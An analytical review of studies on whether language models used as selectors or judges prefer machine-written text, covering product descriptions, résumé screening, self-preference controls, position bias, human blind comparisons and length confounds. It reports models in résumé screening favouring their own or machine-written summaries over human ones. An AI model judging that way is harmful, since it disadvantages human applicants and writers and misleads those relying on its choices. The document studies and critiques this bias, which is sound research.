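*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recomputed the results from the public data and found that all five models making the choice favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, at rates between 77% and 95%. The product result therefore doesn't depend on one unusual model. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the recomputed figures all match the published ones.

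### From a gap to a bias

A model might prefer a machine-written description because it is clearer, so Laurito and colleagues don't treat the preference alone as a bias. They reason that people would notice better writing too, so the rate at which people choose machine text is a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference good writing can explain. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias as the amount by which the models' preference for machine text exceeds people's.

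Six raters are too few to measure that amount well. If people's individual rates of choosing machine text vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the average of six raters would be about 16 points either way, even if each rater judged an unlimited number of pairs. With GPT-4 as the writer, the gap between selectors and people is 53 points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. On this assumption, the product gap is far too large to be explained by which people did the rating, but the other two might be. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary and its findings not definitive.

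Part of the product gap also comes from the human raters, who preferred the sellers' descriptions. The selectors were 39 points above an even split, and the raters were 14 points below it. Actual shoppers might not share the raters' preference.

In the film comparison, the machine summaries may also describe different events from Wikipedia's, because a model that receives only a title and a year has to recall the plot from its training data or invent one. Wikipedia's editors write plot summaries to explain what happens, whereas the selectors were recommending a purchase. A selector may therefore pick the machine version for its content or its suitability for the task rather than its prose style.

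A selector that must recommend something based only on two descriptions isn't obviously wrong to lean towards the more informative one. Laurito and colleagues argue roughly that the selectors are treating prose style as evidence about the product. A consistent preference for either text could be considered a mistake, whatever the human rate, because both describe the same item and neither choice gets the user a better one. The experiment couldn't test whether good prose would make a selector choose a worse product, which would be a clearer mistake.

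It's also uncertain whether the models were responding to authorship. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the prompts didn't identify who wrote each text (experiments with explicit labels are a separate line of work). In reply, Kulveit and colleagues accepted that the models might be reacting to a characteristic AI style, which creates a "halo effect" around the item, but said the harm to human writers would be the same.

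An assistant that picked machine-written descriptions nine times in ten would shift exposure towards them even if those descriptions were better. The forecast about crowding out therefore depends less on whether the preference is a bias than on whether it persists when the items differ in price, reviews and quality.

### Ties and invalid answers

The human and model percentages may not be calculated in the same way. In the study's 2024 preprint, raters chose GPT-4's abstract in 167 of 279 judgements and answered "no preference" in 24. The human rate is 60% with those ties included, as in the preprint, and 65% without them. For the models, the researchers dropped answers without a clear choice.

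The final version also excludes invalid model answers, but its main text gives no rule for human ties. It reports a 61% human preference for GPT-4's abstracts, which matches neither calculation, so the team must have changed the data or the averaging as well.

Ties couldn't plausibly account for the product gap. If the published human figures include ties in the denominator, excluding them would raise the human rate for GPT-4's products from 36% to 89% only if ties made up 60% of all answers. Closing the gap would take ties in 22% of answers for papers and 17% for films. Those shares are well above the 9% in the preprint's data on abstracts, but ties could still account for a good part of the two smaller gaps.

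Counting ties this way also gives indifferent people a lower machine-choice rate than indifferent models. A person who always answered "no preference" would have a rate of 0%, while an indifferent model that always picked the first text would have a rate of 50%, because each text comes first once. Counting each human tie as half a vote for each side would raise the indifferent person's rate to 50% and the preprint's figure for abstracts to 64%.

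Invalid model answers can matter even more. Żatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. As the number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142, the win rate for the machine text rose from 54% to 66% to 70%, the last being the published figure. If each run had 500 trials, as the published one did, GPT-3.5 chose the machine text about 258, 268 and 251 times, while its choices of the human text fell from about 220 to 107. The higher win rate therefore came almost entirely from invalid answers replacing human wins. If the published run had kept invalid answers in the denominator, as the preprint did with human ties, its win rate would have been 50% instead of 70%.

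This many invalid answers is unusual. In the runs for which Laurito and colleagues tabulate invalid answers, Qwen2.5 gave at most two for any kind of item, and GPT-4 gave at most 29 in 500.

### How position hides a preference

Even when a selector sees every pair in both orders, position bias pulls the win rate towards 50%, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose that position settles a fraction f of a selector's choices and that the selector picks the machine text at rate p in the rest. Then

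observed rate = f × 0.5 + (1 − f) × p.

In Laurito and colleagues' example, f is 0.8 and p is 0.9, so a 90% preference produces an observed rate of 58% (0.40 + 0.18).

They describe this selector as picking the first item 80% of the time, which isn't quite right. If position settles 80% of the choices in favour of the first text, about half of the remaining 20% will also go to the first text, so the selector picks the first item 90% of the time. If a selector picked the first item 80% of the time, position would settle only 60% of its choices, and its 90% preference would be measured as 66%.

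The highest first-item rate they report for GPT-4's texts is 73%, which would reduce a 90% preference to about 71%. Żatuchin found stronger position bias in other runs. Llama 3.1 picked the first text 92% of the time when it judged Mixtral's product descriptions, and GPT-3.5 picked the second text 89% of the time in one run on GPT-4's film summaries. In another run of that comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked each position about equally often.

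Position can even reverse a comparison between selectors. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions in 63% of trials, about 20 points below the average rate at which the other selectors chose them. But in 72% of its pairs it picked the same position both times. Solving the formula for p gives

(0.63 − 0.36) / 0.28 = 0.96,

so Llama chose its own text in about 96% of the pairs that it decided on content. On that measure it was slightly keener on its own descriptions than the other selectors were.

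Llama's real preference probably lies between the two figures. The formula that gives 96% assumes that position decides the choice in a random set of pairs, but a selector seems more likely to choose by position when it rates the two texts about equally. Removing those pairs leaves the ones with the clearest winners, which makes the preference look stronger than it is across all pairs.

### A taste for machine text in general

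Self-preference is a language model's tendency to favour its own output beyond what the output's quality explains. If every model favoured only its own writing, a text by GPT-4 would have a special advantage only when GPT-4 was choosing. A general preference for machine text would be worse for human writers, because they would be at a disadvantage with every assistant.

The five-by-five design lets Żatuchin separate the two. The model for the rate at which selector j chooses text by writer i is

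rate = average + (effect of writer i) + (effect of selector j) + γ + noise,

where γ applies only when the writer and the selector are the same model. The writer effect captures how attractive a model's text is to all selectors, and the selector effect captures how strongly a model leans towards machine text in general. What remains, γ, is the extra preference for its own text.

Self-preference was small, at +1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and +5.4 for films. The combined estimate was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.6. To see how easily chance could produce such a result, Żatuchin reassigned the "own" label among the selectors in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave an effect at least as large as the true assignment did. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a combined effect of 5 points, so a large self-preference is unlikely in these five models,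 though a small one remains possible.

In a 2024 experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion, Tan and colleagues gave four models a question with two background passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Applying Żatuchin's method to those results gives an own-text effect of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question will usually agree with the answer the model would give without it, so the effect may reflect agreement on facts. In the product experiment, both descriptions rest on the same facts.

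### Testing self-preference with equally bad answers

Many reports of self-preference come from studies in which a model judges answers to questions, including its own. A model that picks its own answer over a better one may look biased when it is actually unable to tell which is better, because the questions it answers badly tend to be ones that are hard for it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They first find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, according to an answer key or a panel of other models. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference. Then they replace the judge's answer with one by another model that is also worse than the reference, and have the judge vote again. For a question x, the excess is

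Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, reference) − s(x, other model's answer, reference),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If several other models also gave inferior answers, the researchers average over them. A judge that is only confused by hard questions should make the same mistake whoever wrote the bad answer, so its average Δ should be about zero. A judge that favours itself should have a positive one.

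When judging answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own inferior answers 62.0% of the time and other models' inferior answers 42.7% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves an excess of 19.3 points. When judging summaries of CNN news stories, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 67.0% of the time, an excess of −17.8 points. The usual measure would count the 49.2% as self-preference, even though GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often. Both results are based on fewer than 60 questions.

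Across four reproduced experiments and 37,448 judgements, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was clearest on MMLU, where seven of the 11 models still showed a significant excess, and it tended to be stronger in larger models.

Much of the 89.6% reduction comes from subtracting a baseline that the older measure left out. For example, a judge that chose at random would pick its own inferior answer half the time, and the older measure would record 50% self-preference even though the judge had none.

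The control also depends on the two bad answers being about equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues know only that both lost to the same reference, and one may have lost by much more. They found similar results when they compared only answers with the same error or only models of similar ability, so a difference in quality is less of a concern. But for open-ended tasks, they used other language models to determine which answer was worse, and those models may have the same preferences as the judge.

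All the answers in these tests were machine-written, so the control can't rule out the preference for machine over human text that Laurito and colleagues found. But it does weaken the explanation that each model mainly favors its own output.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

A model would need to recognise its own text to favour it for being its own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Each model received two responses and had to pick its own in one version of the test and the better one in another.

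How often a model preferred its own response accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it seemed to recognise that response, depending on the kind of task. Models seemed to recognise their own text well when compared against weaker models, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. This is what we would expect if they claimed whichever response they thought was better.

The models showed some self-recognition beyond that. When the researchers estimated accuracy against an opponent of equal strength, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%. Models were worse at recognising their own text when they saw one response at a time, which is closer to how they would encounter it on the web.

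A model's ability to recognize its own writing can cause it to prefer that writing, if the ability is strong enough. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own writing, and the training also made them more likely to rate it as better. This doesn't show that recognition explains much of the preference in models without such training.

### Résumé screening

The same test is more practical in hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to screen applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had nine language models write a new one from the rest. They then gave each model only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and asked it to pick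 the stronger.

Eight of the nine models favoured their own. Xu and colleagues measure the preference as the rate at which a model selects its own summaries minus the rate at which it selects the human ones, and the eight models scored between 26% and 98%. These figures look like win rates but aren't. In a choice between two texts,

win rate = (1 + difference) / 2,

so the range corresponds to win rates of 63% to 99%.

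The machine summaries might have been better than the human ones, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. One was a regression comparing the two summaries in each pair, adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After the adjustment, the five larger models still favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points, equivalent to win rates of about 84% to 91%. The smallest model had no significant preference for its own text.

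The regression can adjust only for measured differences between the summaries. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models were told to stay within the middle half of that distribution, from 32 to 84 words. Many pairs must therefore have compared a model summary with a much shorter or longer human one. The models also had the whole résumé and could pick out its strongest facts, but counts of word types don't capture whether a summary mentions the right achievement.

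In the other control, nine annotators compared human summaries with machine ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even when the annotators preferred the human one. This is better evidence that the models' preferences differ from people's, but it rests on three annotators for each model, with 30 pairs apiece.

A further test came closer to isolating style by having the models revise the existing human summary for clarity and wording, with instructions to preserve the applicant's experience and qualifications. The preference shrank but remained, and for some models the difference was still above 90%. Polishing the prose therefore seems to be enough for a model to prefer a summary, although the polished summaries may also be better written.

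The study's title attributes these results to self-preference, which the comparison with human summaries can't establish because the machine summary was always the evaluator's own. A model that liked all machine writing would have produced the same results. When models compared their summaries with each other's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 39 points. After adjustment for human judgements of quality, none of the three models tested had a statistically significant self-preference. As with the product descriptions, most of the effect seems to be a preference for machine text that the models share.

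Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting. In each run, a model was given a human and a machine version of five candidates' résumés and chose four of the ten for interview. Without a preference, it should pick two of each kind on average. Across 24 occupations, the machine versions were "23% to 60% more likely" to reach the shortlist, with the largest advantages in business fields such as sales and accounting.

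It's unclear how large this advantage is. If 60% means that the machine versions were 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as the human ones, the machine versions took about 2.5 of the four places. If it means a difference in selection rates, like the study's other measures, they took 3.5. Either way, the advantage in most occupations was smaller than one would expect from the pairwise win rates of around 90%. It would probably be smaller still in a real applicant pool, where candidates differ in their qualifications, because here every machine-written résumé competed with a human-written version of the same résumé.

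The preference also shrank when the researchers told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. Llama's adjusted difference fell from 79% to 30%, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 72% to 60%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the difference to between 23% and 30% for all three evaluators. Much of that reduction may come from randomness in the small models' votes. Two extra judges that voted at random would outvote the evaluator a quarter of the time, which would halve any preference it had, including a justified preference for better writing.

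### Newer models and contrary evidence

All five selectors in the product experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have replaced them several times since, so their 89% is a weak guide to current assistants. Results have changed quickly in related experiments. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports tests of how far models trust human experts compared with algorithms, run in mid-2024 and again in January 2026 with newer models from the same families. The newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often and were better at betting on whichever had the stronger record. Trusting an adviser is a different task from choosing between two texts, but a result about model preferences needs repeating after 18 months.

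Some later work finds little self-preference, or finds bias both for and against a model's own output. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own output and nine favoured the other model's.

People can also be more partial than models. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to health questions, human raters favoured human answers more strongly than any of the AI judges favoured answers from its own model family. When people did the rating, the odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for human answers. The ratio for answers from the judge's own family was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5, while MedGemma, at 0.79, tended to rate its own family's answers lower. The human raters' preference may have been justified if the human answers were better. Either way, a gap between human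 and model choices can come from the human side, as part of the product gap did.

The task may matter as much as the model when a language model chooses between texts. Żatuchin also cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models favoured their own passages when the prompts were about style, but not when they were using retrieved passages to answer factual questions. An assistant looking for a date or a dosage has a reason to choose the page that contains it, even if a person wrote that page in plain prose.

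## Blind comparisons judged by people

People who don't know which text a machine wrote often prefer the machine's, but less consistently than the language models did in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. Five experiments cover medicine, programming, poetry, literary prose and online answers. In the four that counted how often judges chose each text, they chose the machine's in 27% to 79% of comparisons. The range is wide partly because the experiments used different human writers, judges and questions.

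*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on medical questions a few weeks after its release. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested it on programming questions. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes and criticizes an experiment in which Porter and Machery (2024) had people rate poems. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) collected 10,920 judgements of literary prose in one of the largest well-controlled blind comparisons so far. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit.

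| Experiment | Human texts | Judges | Question | Sample | Win rate of machine text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ayers and colleagues | doctors' replies on a Reddit forum | 5 health professionals | which response is better | 195 exchanges | 79% |
| Kabir and colleagues | accepted answers on Stack Overflow | 12 programmers, mostly students | which answer they prefer | 8 questions, 56 rated pairs | 35% |
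| Porter and Machery | poems by ten well-known poets | 696 people | ratings of 14 qualities | 10 poems | none (machine poems rated higher) |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted models | passages by trained writers | 28 trained writers; 516 general readers | which is better written | 150 pairs | 27%; 57% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned models | passages by trained writers | the same two groups | which is better written | 90 pairs | 58%; 70% |
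| Zhang and colleagues | answers from three websites | 100 annotators | which they would like or endorse | 134 pairs | 60% |

### Which humans the machine has to beat

Ayers and colleagues drew questions at random from r/AskDocs, where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer medical questions. They gave each question to ChatGPT and showed its reply and the doctor's to three evaluators, who chose ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The evaluators rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

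The doctors were answering strangers for free, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. A quarter of the doctors' replies were 17 words or shorter. One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor replied that the patient would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call poison control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, how long to do it and which symptoms needed immediate attention. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply.

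The chatbot's win rate fell to 71.4% against doctors' replies that were longer than the median, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Replies in that quarter could be as short as about 62 words, so many were probably still much shorter than the chatbot's.

In later medical studies, the result varied with the quality of the doctors' answers. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The doctors' answers averaged 3.95 out of 5 for quality and ChatGPT's averaged 3.98. In the Reddit experiment, the doctors averaged 3.26 and ChatGPT 4.13. The two groups of evaluators may have used the scale differently, but ChatGPT had a large lead only in the Reddit experiment, where its answers also received much higher quality ratings.

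Longer answers don't always win. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on drug treatment, physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though their median answer was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186. But the blinding failed. Each of the three evaluators recognized the chatbot in at least 69 of 70 cases, so knowing who wrote an answer may have influenced their ratings.

Doctors sometimes score lower than AI outside Reddit too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, three clinicians who didn't know the source of the answers gave an AI assistant's an average of 4.37 out of 5 and other clinicians' 3.58. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with physicians' replies on Reddit. Assessors rated the physicians' replies worse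 on everything except referencing.

Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with stronger human ones, the accepted answers on Stack Overflow. The person who asked each question had marked its accepted answer as the solution, so the human answers had already been through some selection. The researchers used the one answer ChatGPT gave to each question, without picking the best of several.

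People sometimes prefer machine-written text even to carefully edited human writing. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* compared machine-written titles with the published titles of 50 papers from ten leading medical journals, and raters chose the machine-written title 61.8% of the time. But titles are very short, and their writers also have to satisfy editors and journal conventions.

In a feed, a machine-written item competes with the human-written item that would otherwise have appeared. On a popular subject, that item is probably one of the best of many, so a win over a typical volunteer's writing is weak evidence that readers would prefer the machine's item. On an obscure medical question, a hurried 17-word reply may be the only human answer available, and in that case the Reddit comparison is fairly realistic.

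### Who judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared how expert and general readers judged the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage. These writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and models received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work.

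The results are reported as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than win rates do. If readers pick the machine text at rate p, the odds of picking it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of picking the human text are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]².

For writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.13 among the MFA readers (a win rate of 27%) and 1.82 among the general readers (57%). The largest odds ratio in the study, 16.65, corresponds to a win rate of 80%.

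The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After this, MFA readers preferred the machine text 58% of the time, up from 27%, and general readers preferred it 70% of the time, up from 57%. When asked which passage better captured the author's style, MFA readers chose the machine text 74% of the time, up from 29%, and general readers chose it 80% of the time, up from 51%.

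The experts' initial dislike therefore seems to have been of the models' default style. An automated detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning worked by removing giveaways such as clichés. Their analysis only partly supports this, since before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable a passage was and how MFA readers judged it. The fine-tuned model was also trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers' instructions included 20 excerpts.

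The MFA readers may share a particular idea of good prose with the MFA writers, since they trained in similar programmes. They agreed moderately with each other about the quality of the prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, so their 57% is an average over people who hardly agreed about which passage was better. A personalized feed could in principle show each of them something different.

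Inexperienced readers may also prefer whatever is easier to understand, which is how Porter and Machery explain their result on poetry. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short poems in the styles of ten poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and kept the first five for each poet. According to Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and those who were told nothing about authorship rated the machine poems higher. Davis reports that 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

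Davis accepts the explanation but not the conclusion that the machine poems were better. Davis considers them banal, but thinks a reader could still reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one. The choice of human poems increased the difference in difficulty, since four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English and most of the ten poets had not aimed for mass appeal. Davis suggests that Longfellow, Kipling or Frost might have done better. The machine collection also included human writing, since one of ChatGPT's "Chaucer" poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.

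Experts don't always prefer the human text. The health professionals who judged the Reddit experiment preferred the chatbot's replies by a wide margin, though they were also co-authors of the study, which could have influenced them. But *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports a similar comparison in which a large online sample also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality, empathy, liking and trust.

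### What the judges have to decide

A judge can prefer one answer while thinking the other contains better information. In the Reddit experiment, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor who replied listed the warning signs that would mean going to the emergency room. The evaluators rated this reply 4.67 out of 5 for quality and the chatbot's 4.33, but all three chose the chatbot's reply as better. They had rated the chatbot's reply much higher for empathy, at 4.67 against 2.33.

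Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions for correctness and found errors in 52%. Then 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers to eight of the questions. The programmers could run the code and search most of the web, but each had only 20 minutes. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers higher for correctness, with an average of 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

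When the programmers did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT had given wrong answers to five of the eight questions, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been wrong if correctness had played no part in the choice. With only about 20 such choices, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that errors made an answer attractive. But programmers who could reliably spot errors would have chosen ChatGPT mainly on the three questions it answered correctly, and there is no sign that they did.

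Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as the main reason for their preferences, yet the group failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. Several said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. The 52% error rate is long out of date, as it describes the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. But readers can still be misled wherever they can't check an answer themselves, and a ranking system that learns from their choices could repeat their mistakes.

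Zhang and colleagues asked which of two answers people would like or endorse, which is closer to what social media platforms measure. The annotators picked the machine answer in 60.4% of pairs. This is still a stated preference, and votes on the websites followed a different pattern. Among real answers to the same question, those with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning. But when the researchers asked language models to write for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations.

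Language models were also poor at predicting votes. When four models ranked real answers to the same question, the average correlation between their rankings and the actual votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. These are only associations, and votes also depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it. Still, a 60% win rate in the laboratory may not lead to more votes, and none of the five experiments recorded what people would click on.

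In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read argues that people want to prefer human writing, mistake smooth prose for it, and so choose the smooth text. This could have happened with the poems. In another part of Porter and Machery's study, described in *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people guessed whether poems were written by humans or machines. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so they were somewhat inclined to take the machine poems for human ones.

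Read's explanation doesn't fit the online answers. Zhang and colleagues' annotators thought the machine answer looked more human in only 6.7% of pairs, but they preferred it in 60.4%. They therefore preferred the answer that looked less human to them in at least 53.7% of pairs. The two questions appeared together, so the response to one may have influenced the response to the other, but the annotators clearly weren't just choosing whatever looked human.

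### How many votes a study really has

Many of these studies collect several votes on each pair, and votes on the same pair are not independent. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports a comparison of ten pairs of texts. Participants rated the machine text higher in three pairs, and in all three the human text had obvious typos and incomplete sentences. They rated the human text higher in one pair, and there was no difference in the other six. More participants would have seen the same typos, so the result would still have depended on which ten human texts the researchers used.

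The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the votes on a pair are. It is 0 if knowing one judge's vote doesn't help to predict another's on the same pair, beyond the overall win rate, and 1 if all the judges always agree. When every pair has the same number of judges,

effective votes = total votes / [1 + (judges per pair − 1) × ICC].

Suppose ten people judge each of 100 pairs, the machine text wins 60% of the 1,000 votes, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.3. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 shows that the votes carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. The 95% interval around the win rate therefore widens from 57–63% to 54–66%.

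Adding more judges would help little. With 100 pairs and an ICC of 0.3, the effective number of votes can't exceed 100 / 0.3, or about 333, however many people take part. Adding pairs would help much more. If five people judged each of 200 pairs, the same 1,000 votes would be equivalent to about 455 independent votes.

An ICC of 0.3 would widen the Reddit interval only slightly, from the published 75–82% to about 74–83%, because each exchange had only three votes. The scientific titles had 21 raters for each of 50 pairs, so their 1,049 votes would count as only about 150 independent votes, and the interval around 61.8% would widen from 59–65% to 54–70%. Kabir and colleagues' 56 ratings covered only eight questions and would count as about 20 independent ratings. The interval around ChatGPT's 35% win rate would then be roughly 14–56%, so we couldn't be confident that programmers would also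 prefer the human answers on other questions.

Votes by the same judge are also related, and adding more pairs doesn't fix that. The Reddit experiment had only five judges, so one person with unusual taste could noticeably change the result, as with Laurito and colleagues' small panel. Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for this by grouping each reader's votes when they calculated their margins of error. They also analysed the 30 fine-tuned models separately, and the machine text won more than half of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors. That is stronger evidence than the total of 10,920 judgements because it shows that a few unusually good or bad passages didn't produce the result.

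Using the majority verdict for each pair also avoids counting related votes separately, but it changes the size of the effect. If three judges each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the machine text, the majority will choose it about 65% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) uses majority votes to analyse a comparison with the same design as Chakrabarty and colleagues'. It reports that fine-tuning shifted the experts' preference on writing quality by 45 percentage points, whereas the individual votes shifted by about 31.

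A very large audience can't make up for a small number of pairs. In March 2026, the New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between human and machine-written passages in five pairs. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the machine text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this result as independent support for their findings. If the quiz's readers agreed with each other as little as the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study did, using that study's kappa of 0.08 in place of the intraclass correlation, their votes would carry at most as much information as 5 / 0.08, or about 63, independent votes. The interval around 54% would then run from about 42% to 66%.

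The choice of passages was also unusual. The blogger mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?* that the AI model Claude chose the human passages, not all of them especially good, before writing its own versions. According to FlowingData (2026), the passages were also too short to require sustained coherence, and longer ones would probably favour human writers.

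## Length, fluency and format: confounds and how to control them

ChatGPT's replies in the Reddit experiment were about four times as long as the doctors', so some of the votes for ChatGPT may have been votes for the longer reply. Language models also often write more smoothly than people do, and use more headings and lists. Researchers can remove the effect of these features from a comparison in several ways, though each can fail. Whether they should remove it depends on the question they are asking. If readers prefer machine texts because they are longer, and machine texts are also longer in real feeds, a figure corrected for length will understate how often readers prefer them there.

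### How much these features matter

Scale AI runs a chat application in which users sometimes compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. Users could also declare a tie.)

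Language models that judge answers show a similar pattern. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines how models rank answers to medical questions. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, an answer twice as long as another placed 1.31 ranks higher on average, after adjustment for which model wrote it and where it appeared. In a set of medical conversations, answers twice as long placed 1.7 to 3.0 ranks higher.

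None of this proves that judges like length for its own sake, because a longer answer usually contains more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, uses pairs in which the better answer is already known. It defines length bias as

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

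A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 25 points. If the two groups of pairs are equally hard, a judge that responds only to quality should score about zero, even if longer answers are usually better. Few comparisons of human and machine writing can use this measure, because researchers rarely know in advance which essay or post is better.

Formatting also affects votes. Two of the OpenAI models in Scale AI's comparison, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text without Markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and lists. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. Tone matters too. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of votes on another comparison site, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because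 some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

Fluency is more worrying, because readers can mistake it for accuracy. Wu and colleagues, in a 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics paper, found that people rating health notes often made this mistake. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji separated the two by asking crowd workers, experts and language models to rate machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, likewise found that model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate measures of knowledge and safety.

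### Word limits

The simplest way to control length is to tell the model how much to write, but models often miss the target. Zarei and colleagues asked four models to summarize each article in a tenth of its length. GPT-OSS-120b came within 10% of the target in 60% of its first drafts and Qwen3-235B in half of them, but Kimi K2 did so in only a fifth and GLM-4.5-Air in just 7%. An experimenter who only put a limit in the prompt could therefore be comparing texts of quite different lengths.

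To enforce the limit, the researchers used a program that counted the words in each draft and gave the model the difference from the target. The model then revised the draft up to 100 times. Only four of the 800 summaries never reached the target range, and those were within 17% of the target. The number of revisions barely correlated with the judges' preferences, so repeated revision doesn't seem to have made the summaries noticeably worse.

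The limit may not have fully removed the effect of length. Winning summaries were only about one word longer than losing ones on average, but individual pairs could differ by more. Longer summaries still won 57% of the time, which may reflect their length or an extra fact they had room for.

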